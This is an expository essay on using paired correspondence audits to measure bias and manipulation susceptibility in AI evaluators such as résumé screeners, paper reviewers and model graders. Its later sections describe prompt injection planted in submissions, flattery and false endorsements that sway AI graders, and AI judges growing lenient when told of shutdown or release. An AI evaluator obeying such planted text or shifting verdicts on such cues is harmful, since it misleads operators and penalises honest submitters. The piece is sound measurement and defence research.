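# Adapting labor-market correspondence audits to test whether AI evaluators can be manipulated

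## How paired tests of employers work, and what an AI evaluator is

A paired test compares how one decision-maker treats two submissions that differ in a single respect. Economists and sociologists use it mainly to measure discrimination. Two applicants with equal qualifications, one Black and one white, apply for the same job, and the researchers record which of them the employer invites to an interview. One trial proves little, since an employer may prefer one applicant for many reasons. But if employers prefer the white applicant more often than the Black applicant over hundreds of trials, qualifications cannot explain the gap, because the researchers made them equal. Researchers can use the same design to test an AI system that judges submissions, by adding an attempt to sway the judgment to only one of two otherwise identical versions.

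Researchers developed paired tests to address a weakness in earlier studies, which took survey data on wages or employment, adjusted for schooling, experience and other measured traits, and treated any remaining difference between groups as discrimination. Neumark's *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012) gives the standard objection that the measured traits may miss real differences in productivity between the groups, so the remaining difference has no clear interpretation. Adjusting for more variables does not reliably help. Bertrand and Duflo's *Field Experiments on Discrimination* (2016) points out that minority workers may move into industries where they expect fair treatment. An analysis that adjusts for industry can then show no gap even though discrimination influenced where people work. In a paired test, the researchers create the applicants, so they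 know what information the employer has about them.

### From actors to letters

The first tests used people, and the research institute Political and Economic Planning ran the earliest study in 1967, according to the British Academy's *How ethnic minorities are still discriminated against in the UK job market*. *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015) describes the procedure for housing, and tests of employers follow much the same steps. Researchers recruit testers without unusual traits, train them, and draw a random sample of advertised homes. They pair a white tester with a minority tester for each home and assign both similar incomes and household details. The two visit the agent separately, in most studies in random order, and each fills in a form about what the agent offered without consulting the other.

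Devah Pager's 2003 study of criminal records, which Bertrand and Duflo describe, used this method with 350 employers. Two white testers formed one team and two Black testers another, and within each team the testers took turns presenting themselves as having a record. White testers got a callback 34 percent of the time without a record and 17 percent with one. For Black testers the figures were 14 and 5 percent. Because teammates took turns, a difference in charm between them could not be mistaken for the effect of the record. Researchers cannot rotate race between testers this way, so they can only look for two people who are alike in everything else.

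That search never fully succeeds. Bertrand and Duflo list what researchers typically match (height, weight, age, dialect, dress, hairstyle) and report critics' objection that many differences between two people will remain after several days of joint training. Testers also usually know what the study is about. In one well-known set of audits, the first day of training included an introduction to employment discrimination, and a tester who expects unequal treatment may unintentionally behave in a way that brings it about. Because testers don't actually want the job, such beliefs have more room to affect the interview. Hiring, training, sending out and debriefing testers is also expensive.

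A correspondence audit is a paired test done in writing with fictitious applicants. Gaddis (2018), in *Audit Studies*, recommends reserving that term for tests by mail, telephone or internet and using "in-person audit" for tests with live testers. In a written test, the researcher can put either applicant's name on the same résumé, and no tester's manner can influence the employer. Each extra application costs little. Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke published a study with written applications in 1970, but economists took up the method in large numbers only after 2004.

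Letters, however, elicit only an employer's first response, so a correspondence audit cannot show who gets the job or at what wage. One objection from the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman, about employers who hire only applicants above some standard, applies to letters as much as to actors.

### Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés

Many later correspondence audits closely follow the experiment in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004). Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 Sunday job advertisements in *The Boston Globe* and *The Chicago Tribune* for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs. They excluded advertisements that asked applicants to call or come in person.

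The researchers adapted real résumés that job seekers had posted online more than six months earlier. They removed names and contact details, and replaced schools and employers so that Boston résumés could be used in Chicago and vice versa. Before assigning names, they sorted the résumés into higher and lower quality, then widened the difference by adding features such as a certificate, a foreign language or an honor to the better ones.

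The researchers used birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979 to pick first names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago, 30 for each name, what race they associated with it. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many respondents did not associate these names with African-Americans, even though the names were distinctively African-American in the birth records.

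Most employers received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. The researchers randomly chose one of each to carry an African-American-sounding name and gave the other two white-sounding names. They set up a voice mailbox with its own number for each combination of race, sex, city and résumé quality, and counted a callback whenever an employer phoned or e-mailed to arrange an interview.

Half of the 4,870 résumés had white-sounding names and half had African-American-sounding names. The callback rate was 9.65 percent for white names and 6.45 percent for Black names, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. An applicant needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback with a white name and about 15 with a Black name. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimate that a white name raised callbacks as much as eight more years of experience would. A better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50 to 10.79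 percent for white names but only from 6.19 to 6.70 percent for Black names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

The four résumés sent to each employer differed from one another. Names were assigned at random, so the same résumé carried a white name for some employers and a Black name for others. This balanced résumé quality across the whole sample, though not within each set of four. Random assignment also shows that the names caused the gap in callbacks, but not what employers inferred from them. A first name can suggest social class as well as race, so Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callbacks for each name with the education of mothers who had chosen it, and found little relationship.

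### The four outcomes of a pair

The simplest design has two submissions and a yes-or-no verdict on each, so every pair has one of four outcomes. Each letter stands for the number of pairs with that outcome.

| | Second version succeeds | Second version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First version succeeds** | both succeed (a) | only the first succeeds (b) |
| **First version fails** | only the second succeeds (c) | neither succeeds (d) |

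With n pairs in all, the first version's success rate is (a + b)/n and the second version's is (a + c)/n. Subtracting one from the other gives the net difference:

(a + b)/n − (a + c)/n = (b − c)/n

Only discordant pairs, in which one version succeeds and the other fails, affect the difference. Pairs in which both succeed cancel out, and pairs in which neither succeeds add nothing to the numerator.

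In an invented example of 1,000 pairs, both versions succeed in 190, neither in 710, only the first in 60, and only the second in 40. The success rates are 25 and 23 percent, and the net difference is (60 − 40)/1,000, or 2 percentage points. In a second invented example, both succeed in 230 pairs, neither in 750, only the first in 20, and only the second in none. The rates and the net difference are the same, but the number of discordant pairs falls from 100 to 20, and no decision-maker prefers the second version.

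Oh and Yinger therefore distinguish a gross measure, the share of tests that favored the white tester, from a net measure, which subtracts the share that favored the minority tester. In the 2012 national study of rental housing, white renters got better treatment than their Black partners in 28.4 percent of tests and worse treatment in 19.6 percent, so the gross measure is 28.4 percent and the net measure is 8.8 percentage points. The gross measure can exaggerate discrimination because some differences in treatment happen by chance, such as when an apartment goes to someone else between the two visits. The net measure can understate discrimination if some agents favor Black renters, for instance in largely minority neighborhoods, because the subtraction cancels discrimination against Black renters with discrimination against white renters.

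Bertrand and Mullainathan's results can also be counted by advertisement. Of 1,323 advertisements, 1,103 produced no callbacks. Employers favored the white names in 111 cases (8.39 percent) and the Black names in 46 (3.48 percent), for a net difference of 4.91 points. This is larger than the 3.20 points above because each advertisement counts once, however many résumés it received. In the 111 advertisements that favored white names, those names got 130 more callbacks than Black names. In the 46 that favored Black names, those names got 52 more than white names. The difference of 78 callbacks, divided by the 2,435 résumés of each kind, gives the 3.20 points.

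Some researchers send each employer only one application, with the name drawn at random, and compare averages across employers. Gaddis notes that this is less likely to arouse suspicion. But researchers then can't tell how the same employer would have treated the other name, so they can't construct the table. Oh and Yinger add that the estimates are less precise for a given number of applications.

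### The same test on large companies

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters ran the design at a scale large enough to study individual companies. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 very large firms, aiming for 125 jobs per firm, each in a different county. Each job received up to four pairs of applications, with a day or two between pairs. In each pair, one applicant was randomly assigned a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. By the later rounds, the researchers' own software was submitting most of the applications.

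Within 30 days, employers had contacted about 25 percent of applicants with white names and 23 percent of those with Black names. After adjustment for region, timing and other résumé details, a Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The gap was about 9 percent of the Black contact rate, much smaller than the 50 percent in the Boston and Chicago experiment, partly because these employers answered far more applications of every kind.

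Discrimination varied widely among firms. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women had almost exactly the same contact rate overall, but some firms favored men and others favored women, and the gender gap had a standard deviation across firms of 2.7 points. An average difference of zero can therefore occur alongside considerable unequal treatment, whether the average is taken over firms or over several AI systems.

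### AI evaluators, bias and manipulation

An AI evaluator is an AI system that scores, ranks or selects submissions. It takes the employer's place in the test, receiving a document and returning a verdict that somebody may act on.

The AI evaluator most similar to an employer is a résumé screener. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) simulated one in *Before a Human Reads the Name* by having five language models act as recruiters. They used twelve versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, with the same work history, education and skills but different names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive wording. The models estimated a salary, suggested jobs and wrote a short recommendation. An AI reviewer of scientific papers reads a manuscript and returns comments and a score or a recommendation to accept or reject. A model that grades other models' answers receives a question and one or more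 answers, and returns a mark or a preference. Developers use these grades to compare models and train new ones, so grading errors can carry over into the new models.

An AI evaluator that keeps no memory between requests can judge the same document twice, which makes one part of the test easier. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send different résumés and rely on the random draw. An AI evaluator's verdict is also often a number, such as a salary or a score out of ten. In that case, researchers can subtract one number from the other, and the four outcomes apply only if someone sets a pass mark.

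What the test measures depends on what differs between the versions. An evaluator shows bias when its verdict depends on who submits. Manipulation is content meant to raise the verdict without adding evidence of merit, for example a passage in a paper that addresses the AI reviewer and asks for a high score. Manipulation susceptibility is how far such content moves the verdict when merit is held fixed. Write V(m, s, x) for the average verdict on a submission of merit m from submitter s, where x is 1 if the submission contains a given manipulation and 0 if it does not. Then:

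- bias between submitters A and B = V(m, A, 0) − V(m, B, 0)
- manipulation susceptibility = V(m, s, 1) − V(m, s, 0)

Either quantity can be large while the other is zero. Removing authors' names from papers before an AI reviewer receives them eliminates one source of bias, but leaves in any passage written to influence the reviewer. Conversely, an evaluator might ignore every such passage and still give higher marks to famous authors. Bias also harms a particular group, whereas any submitter can use manipulation, which harms those who don't.

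In practice, the boundary between bias and manipulation is less clear. Keita and colleagues, who were studying bias, used words such as "decisive" in their male versions and "empathetic" in their female versions as cues to gender. In a separate experiment on 300 résumés, they varied this wording independently of the name, honorific and pronouns. The male-coded wording raised the estimated salary in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role they tested. But an applicant of either sex can write "decisive", and one who does so only because the screener rewards it comes close to manipulation. Whether it counts as manipulation depends on whether the word is any evidence of merit, a question that doesn't arise when only the name changes.

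An evaluator has integrity if its verdicts depend on merit and not on attempts to influence it. Integrity covers every attempt a submitter might make, while a paired test tries only those the researchers thought of. The correspondence audit offers a way to measure susceptibility to one manipulation at a time. The question is whether that measurement can be trusted when the decision-maker is an AI system and the treatment is an attempt at influence. A related question is which of the problems that labor economists found in their own audits recur, change or disappear.

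## Paired tests of language models for bias

Researchers could reuse most of what they had developed for auditing employers, because a language model can evaluate an application given only its text and a short instruction. Lippens (2024), in *Computer says 'no'*, took 1,920 real vacancies from the Flemish public employment agency and created 18 fictitious applicants for each, one man and one woman from each of nine ethnic groups. The résumés for each vacancy were identical except for the applicant's name. A June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model then used in the free version of ChatGPT, rated from 1 to 100 how likely it would be to invite each applicant to an interview.

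Applicants with Dutch names averaged 67.6 points. Every other group scored lower, by 0.96 points (white Americans) to 2.42 points (Eastern Europeans). Men and women scored about the same. Lippens attributes the penalty for white American names partly to language, because the vacancies and résumés were in Dutch. Language is less likely to explain the 0.88-point gap between white and Black American names.

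For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) obtained real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request. They used the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview. They wrote eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, changing names, titles and pronouns and removing details that would contradict the assigned race or sex. Eight models from three companies scored the versions from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones.

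Gaebler and colleagues also checked whether the models recognized the applicant's intended race and sex by asking each model to state them. In most cases, more than 90 percent of the answers matched what the researchers intended. Without such a check, a finding of no bias could mean that the model had not connected the name with any group. They then reran the test on GPT-3.5 with reworded instructions, without the interviews, and with a mostly white West Virginia district in place of the Texas one, and the pattern persisted each time.

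### Fourteen models, one procedure

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used the same procedure to test fourteen models from eight providers. They created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings in the United States, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. The model saw one applicant at a time and answered yes or no to offering a phone interview. The table gives the results for seven of the models. A positive gap means the model favored applicants with white names.

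| Model | Applicants advanced | Only white name succeeds | Only Black name succeeds | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
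| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was the only one that significantly favored white names. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favored Black names and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested. In a parallel test of thirteen models, GPT-3.5-turbo was again the only one that favored men, and ten of the other twelve favored women.

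Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across model generations and suggest that developers' efforts to train out bias first overcorrected, then brought the models closer to neutrality. But the evidence that older models favored white names comes from a single model, and the later models show no steady trend. Two Llama models released four months apart differ by almost three points, and the larger model is close to zero. The researchers also did not compare any model before and after such training, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

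The gap for GPT-3.5-turbo is about as large in percentage points as the one Kline, Rose and Walters found among large employers. It is much smaller relative to the success rate, a little over 2 percent compared with 9 percent in their study, because the model advanced nearly everyone.

To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only discordant pairs. If only the white name succeeds in b pairs and only the Black name in c pairs, the test statistic is

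(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A model with no preference would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5 percent of the time. Gemma-4-31B had 547 discordant pairs, which gives 160²/547, or about 47. GPT-oss-120b had 2,803, which gives 38²/2,803, or about 0.5. By this test, only Gemma favors one group. Yet GPT-oss gave the two applicants different verdicts in 12 percent of pairs, while Gemma did so in only 2 percent. GPT-oss may respond to names in ways that cancel out, or its answers may be unstable, and these counts can't distinguish the two.

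### Prestige in AI peer review

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, applied the design to scientific publishing instead of hiring. Their base documents were ten research articles published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in early 2025, covering the physical, biological and social sciences. They removed the authors' names, but GPT-4o-mini, the model they audited, could still identify who had written six of them. They therefore altered the titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

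The researchers then submitted each paper under invented authors, one at a time, each with one of 40 names signaling sex and race and one of four universities. Harvard and Stanford represented high prestige. Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus, public universities in the same two states, represented low prestige. Ten papers, 40 names and four universities make 1,600 combinations. The researchers submitted each combination 50 times and added 500 submissions with no author, or 80,500 in total. They did this for each of five prompts, for a total of 402,500 responses. The prompts asked for an editor's quality score, an editor's decision whether to reject the paper without review, a reviewer's quality score, a reviewer's comments, and a reviewer's recommendation.

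University prestige had the most consistent effect. Identical papers attributed to less prestigious universities got quality scores about 1.0 percent lower from the editor prompt and 0.6 percent lower from the reviewer prompt. The editor penalty appeared in all three fields, at 0.5 percent in the physical sciences, 1.1 percent in the biological sciences and 1.7 percent in the social sciences. The reviewer prompt also recommended rejection more often for papers from less prestigious universities (7.2 percent versus 6.7 percent), but this difference was barely statistically significant. Sex and race changed quality scores by 0.3 percent or less on average. However, the gap between women and men in recommended rejections was 1.6 percentage points less favorable to women at the less prestigious universities than at the prestigious ones.

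Naming any author lowered the reviewer prompt's rejection rate by 1.7 points, about a quarter of the average rate. This effect is larger than that of prestige but harder to interpret, because the comparison uses only 500 anonymous responses per prompt and adding an author line changes more about a manuscript than the author's status.

The choice of papers probably limited how much an author's name could affect decisions. The editor prompt produced rejections for almost exactly 10 percent of submissions whether or not it included an author, as would happen if the same one of the ten papers were rejected nearly every time. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter at least as much for weaker, unpublished papers, where more decisions are close, but they did not test any.

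To look for a cause, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1-nano, invent 8,000 CVs for the same authors. It gave tenure to 54.6 percent of the men and 31.1 percent of the women, compared with national figures of 53.7 and 40.8 percent. It also gave tenure far more often at prestigious universities, although tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive ones. The model evidently associates prestige with success. Because a different model reviewed the papers, this is only indirect evidence about why the reviews differed.

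### What changes when the decision-maker is a machine

Howell and colleagues could submit each manuscript 8,050 times per prompt because each request was independent. A language model retains nothing from earlier requests unless the surrounding software supplies it. The two versions in a pair can therefore differ only in the treatment, unlike the résumés Bertrand and Mullainathan sent to each employer.

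Resubmitting the same document also shows how much verdicts vary without any treatment. Most models choose their words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli 2026) tested eleven models on student essays and found that only one was fully consistent, even at temperature zero. If two identical submissions get different verdicts in 3 percent of pairs, a treatment that also changes the verdict in 3 percent of pairs, equally often in each direction, gives no sign of an effect. However, fifty verdicts on one paper are not equivalent to verdicts on fifty papers.

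Whether an evaluator remembers earlier requests depends on the product. Howell and colleagues sent their requests through OpenAI's programming interface to avoid the stored history of a ChatGPT account. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hiring vendor pymetrics, which scores applicants on online games, keeps the results and reuses them if the same person applies for another job within 330 days. An auditor who submits matched applications to a deployed system therefore has to find out what it stores.

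Machine audits are also fast and cheap. Bertrand and Mullainathan needed about ten months to send 4,870 résumés, while Lippens processed 34,560 applications in about eight hours. Sunkavalli paid about $460 for 110,571 calls, less than half a cent each. Researchers can therefore test many more combinations of cues, but some will appear to matter by chance. If k independent tests each have a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^k. This is 87 percent for 40 tests, the number Howell and colleagues ran on effects within each prestige group.

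They used Holm's correction, which for k tests compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on until one exceeds its threshold. A higher rejection rate for Black authors at prestigious universities had a p-value of 0.027 before the correction and 0.914 after it. The extra penalty for women at less prestigious universities remained statistically significant after the correction.

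An audit of employers averages over many people who decide separately, so a larger sample gives a better estimate for employers in general. In a paired test of a language model, one model takes the place of those thousands of employers, and more queries only measure that model more precisely. Gao and colleagues have 24,024 pairs per model but only fourteen models from which to generalize.

Employers that rely on the same evaluator can also end up rejecting the same applicants. Bommasani and colleagues studied four million applications that pymetrics' algorithms screened for 156 employers. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4 percent from all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. In the data from Kline, Rose and Walters' field experiment, by contrast, assuming independent decisions accurately predicted how often every employer rejected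 the same applicant. A manipulation that works on a shared evaluator could likewise succeed at every organization that uses it.

### Why results disagree in sign

Lippens found that GPT-3.5 gave Black American names lower scores than white American ones, while Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favored minority applicants. Lippens used the June 2023 version and Gaebler and colleagues used the January 2024 version, but their audits also differed in language, country, occupation and the material given to the model. Such differences are typical, and Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) point out in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that comparing audits that differ in this way can't isolate the effect of any one design choice.

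Results can differ even between audits of the same model version. Geiger, O’Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, cite two résumé audits of the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive bias by sex and race. The other found no bias by sex or race, but did find discrimination by pregnancy status and political affiliation.

In several studies, changing one element of the test reversed the direction of the measured bias. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) signaled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label, and for some models the direction of the racial gap depended on which cue was used. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), inclusive wording in job advertisements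 led models to favor non-white candidates, while wording about cultural fit put those candidates at a disadvantage.

The form of the question can create a gap between groups even when the model is not biased. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports 41,717 comparisons in which a model had to choose between two résumés. The forced choice and the order of the résumés made one group appear to be selected only 0.39 times as often as the other.

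Averaging over groups can also hide opposite effects. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), a GPT model scored Black women 0.379 points above white men, white women 0.223 points above them, and Black men 0.303 points below them. Relative to white men, the average is then (0.379 − 0.303)/2 = 0.038 for Black applicants and (0.223 + 0)/2 ≈ 0.112 for white applicants. An audit that reported only race would show a small penalty for Black applicants but not that Black women scored highest.

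### Findings belong to a dated version

Geiger and colleagues isolated the effect of the model version by sending the same 98,800 prompts to four versions of ChatGPT. The prompts asked what salary a new graduate should request or an employer should offer, and varied the graduate's pronouns, major and university. Five of the six historically Black colleges ranked in the lower half of the universities by recommended salary in both versions of GPT-3.5, but five of the six ranked in the upper half in GPT-4 Turbo. Auditors who each tested only one version could therefore have reached opposite conclusions.

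Sunkavalli measured how much an update changes scores in general. Twelve models each graded 977 Brazilian practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Among them were five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider, and the average score changed in every pair:

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
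| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | −71 |

If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its students' scores would have fallen by 133 points for the same writing. The provider also withdrew access to Sonnet 4 during the study, so Sunkavalli could not use it for the English essays. All the models ran on a hosting service, and a change in the service's software could have contributed to the shifts.

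A paired test has some protection against such changes. If an update adds the same number k to every score, manipulation susceptibility stays the same:

[V(m, s, 1) + k] − [V(m, s, 0) + k] = V(m, s, 1) − V(m, s, 0)

This holds only if the same version of the evaluator judges both submissions. If the provider updates the model between them, k enters the difference and looks like an effect of the treatment. An update can also change how strongly the evaluator responds to the treatment, as Geiger and colleagues' results for universities show. If there is a pass mark, even a uniform shift in scores changes which submissions are close enough to the mark for the treatment to change whether they pass.

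Researchers can limit these problems by recording the exact model version and test date, testing both members of a pair close together in time, and repeating part of the audit later. Sunkavalli estimates that regrading a fixed set of 20 essays would usually detect four of the five shifts, but that detecting the smallest, 19 points, would take about 100 essays. To track susceptibility to manipulation, the fixed set would have to consist of matched pairs, because regrading ordinary essays can show that scores have changed but not whether a manipulation has become more effective.

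## The treatment: from an applicant's name to an attempt at influence

To test for manipulation, researchers add a piece of text to each document instead of changing a name. For each document, they subtract the verdict without the text from the verdict with it. The average of these differences estimates how susceptible the evaluator is to manipulation on documents like those in the sample.

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) calculated an average of this kind for AI judges that labeled other models' answers safe or unsafe. They counted "unsafe" as 1 and "safe" as 0, so a negative value meant that the added text had made the judge more lenient. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), language models acted as jurors and read a case with or without a statement from the defendant. The measure there is instead severity without the statement minus severity with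 it, so a positive value means leniency.

The juror study also reports how many verdicts became milder, became harsher or stayed the same. About 70 to 80 percent stayed the same, which the average effect cannot show. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average, as they do in the net measure in housing tests, so it also cannot show how often a statement backfires, which a defendant would want to know.

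### When zero is the right answer

An evaluator that estimates merit should change its verdict only when it receives evidence about merit. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this condition exact. Suppose every submission is either strong or weak, and the evaluator reads an added sentence. Then:

odds of strong after reading = odds before × P(sentence | strong) / P(sentence | weak)

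The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If strong and weak submitters are equally likely to include the sentence, the ratio is 1 and the sentence should not change the verdict. A sentence telling the evaluator to award top marks is an example, because anyone can easily write it. But if 30 percent of strong applicants and 10 percent of weak ones report a relevant certificate, the ratio is 3, and an applicant who had a 50 percent chance of being strong has a 75 percent chance after reporting it.

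For a name, the right answer is zero even if the ratio is not 1. Economists call it statistical discrimination when an employer uses a trait such as race or sex to estimate merit she cannot observe. An article in Chicago Booth Review traces the theory to Edmund Phelps, Kenneth Arrow, Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain. In their account, an employer who knows little about an applicant falls back on information she has, or thinks she has, about the applicant's group. Her belief about the group may be accurate, but American law still does not let her reject a tall woman for a job that requires height on the grounds that women are shorter on average. Auditors who test names therefore don't need to find out whether a name predicts productivity. No comparable rule forbids an evaluator to learn from what a submitter writes, so auditors who test added text do need to find out whether it predicts merit.

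An AI evaluator can use wording much as such an employer uses group membership. If confident writers usually did better work in its training examples, it may treat a confident tone as a sign of quality. Unlike group membership, though, a sentence can be copied by anyone. Once 30 percent of weak applicants also report the certificate, truthfully or not, the likelihood ratio falls to 1, and the sentence no longer helps distinguish strong applicants from weak ones.

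Rewarding a phrase tends to make it stop indicating whatever it once did, whereas a stereotype about a group can become true because people act on it. Bertrand and Duflo point out that employers and teachers who expect less of a group invest less in its members, which can create the difference they expected.

A negative effect can also be correct. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, say that a fair judge of mathematical solutions should give the same score regardless of rhetoric or, ideally, detect and penalize attempts at manipulation. Bayes' rule supports a penalty if weak submitters are more likely to make the attempt, because the likelihood ratio is then below 1. The penalty is unfair, however, if someone else, such as a résumé-writing service, inserted the text. An organization should decide before the audit whether it wants its evaluator to ignore manipulation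 or penalize it, but in either case manipulation should not improve the verdict. An evaluator that rewards manipulation in half the documents and penalizes it by the same amount in the other half fails this standard, even though the average effect is zero.

### Four kinds of manipulation

The correct response depends on what the added text contains, so it helps to separate four kinds.

| Kind of manipulation | What the text contains | Correct change in the verdict |
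|---|---|---|
| Command | An instruction to the evaluator about the verdict or how to reach it | None, or a penalty |
| Praise or pressure | Flattery, or an appeal to pity, effort or fairness, without evidence | None, or a penalty |
| Statement about consequences | What will happen to the submitter or others after a high or low verdict | None, if the verdict is a measure of merit |
| False factual claim | A qualification, result or endorsement that does not exist | Depends on whether the evaluator could have checked it |

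Commands have no close counterpart in audits of employers, because a recruiter who finds an order in a résumé has no reason to obey it. A language model, however, receives both its operator's instructions and the submitter's document as text, and may follow an instruction it finds in the document. Security researchers call planting such an instruction prompt injection.

The seven persuasion techniques that Hwang and colleagues tested fall into two of the other kinds. Four use praise or pressure: flattering the evaluator, asking it to reciprocate the submitter's effort, appealing for pity, or suggesting that an evaluator that values logic will naturally agree. Two are claims about other people's opinions, that an expert has approved the solution or that most people accept it. The seventh implies that the evaluator has approved similar work before, which a model that keeps no memory between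 requests cannot check.

An applicant may truthfully say that she will lose her visa if the employer rejects her, but this consequence is no evidence that she can do the job. Whether consequences should matter is less clear when the verdict decides whether to approve something as well as measuring its quality, because a sensible decision-maker demands more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. Gupta and colleagues told AI judges that low scores would lead to the evaluated model's retraining or permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. The prospect of release mostly made the judges more lenient, although the researchers had expected it to make them stricter.

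Gupta and colleagues put these sentences in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. Submitters can't normally write there, so the experiment measures how judges respond to their operator. The same sentence inside a submission could have a smaller or larger effect.

### Is accepting a false claim a failure of integrity?

A false claim, unlike flattery, would be relevant if it were true. An employer who interviews an applicant because of an invented degree has weighed the degree as she normally would, but has failed to check it.

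Whether an evaluator's integrity has failed depends largely on what information it had. Hwang and colleagues used solutions with deliberate errors, and human reviewers then checked them. If the submitter adds that an expert has validated such a solution, the working shows that the claim is false. An evaluator that raises its score fails in integrity because it has relied on the submitter's assurance instead of examining the solution, as it was supposed to.

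A certificate on a résumé is different, because an honest applicant who has it and a dishonest one who lacks it can submit identical text. An evaluator that sees only the résumé cannot tell them apart. It could avoid being deceived by ignoring all such claims, but honest applicants would then lose credit for real qualifications. Accepting a false claim is therefore a failure of verification, which the employer can remedy by asking for proof. If the evaluator could have looked up the certificate in a public register and did not, the failure is still one of verification, but the evaluator is partly responsible.

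An unsupported endorsement from a submitter deserves little weight, even when nobody can disprove it, because the submitter benefits if the evaluator accepts it. An evaluator too weak to check a mathematical solution may be right to rely on an expert, but here its only evidence of the expert's opinion is the submitter's claim. If it gives that claim as much weight as an independent reference, better fact-checking would only partly solve the problem.

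The boundary is also hard to draw by tone. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested AI judges that read images as well as text. When the image, question and answer stayed the same, ordinary plausible explanations shifted judgments about as much as deliberate persuasion did. A filter that removed only obviously persuasive language would therefore miss much of the effect.

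Auditors can separate the two failures by testing two versions of each false claim, one that the rest of the document contradicts and one that no reader of the document could check. If the first version raises the verdict, the evaluator is accepting claims against the evidence it has. If the second raises it, the size of the increase shows how much the organization depends on submitters' honesty. No single remedy could reduce the sum of the two effects to zero.

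### Integrity tests of human gatekeepers

Researchers have tested human decision-makers' resistance to improper requests in much the same way. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, is the largest example. It tested firms that set up shell companies, which exist on paper but have no real business. Criminals use these companies to hide money, so international rules require the firms to identify their customers. The researchers posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. The emails requested a confidential company and asked which identity documents the firm would need.

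The control email, which the researchers called the placebo, came from a consultant in a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. The other emails made the same basic request but changed or added details. In one, the consultant lived in a country with widespread corruption and worked in government procurement. Another mentioned the international identification rule, and a third offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The researchers randomly assigned each firm one of the emails and compared average responses across the groups.

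The offer of a premium is the treatment closest to a manipulation. Ideally, it would have made firms stricter rather than having no effect, because international guidance lists such offers as a warning sign. The table excludes the separate sample of United States firms.

| Response | Control email (1,118 sent) | Premium offered (381 sent) |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for certified identification | 18.9% | 14.2% |
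| Asked for weaker identification | 16.5% | 17.6% |
| Asked for no identification | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| Refused | 11.1% | 12.3% |
| Did not reply | 44.9% | 49.9% |

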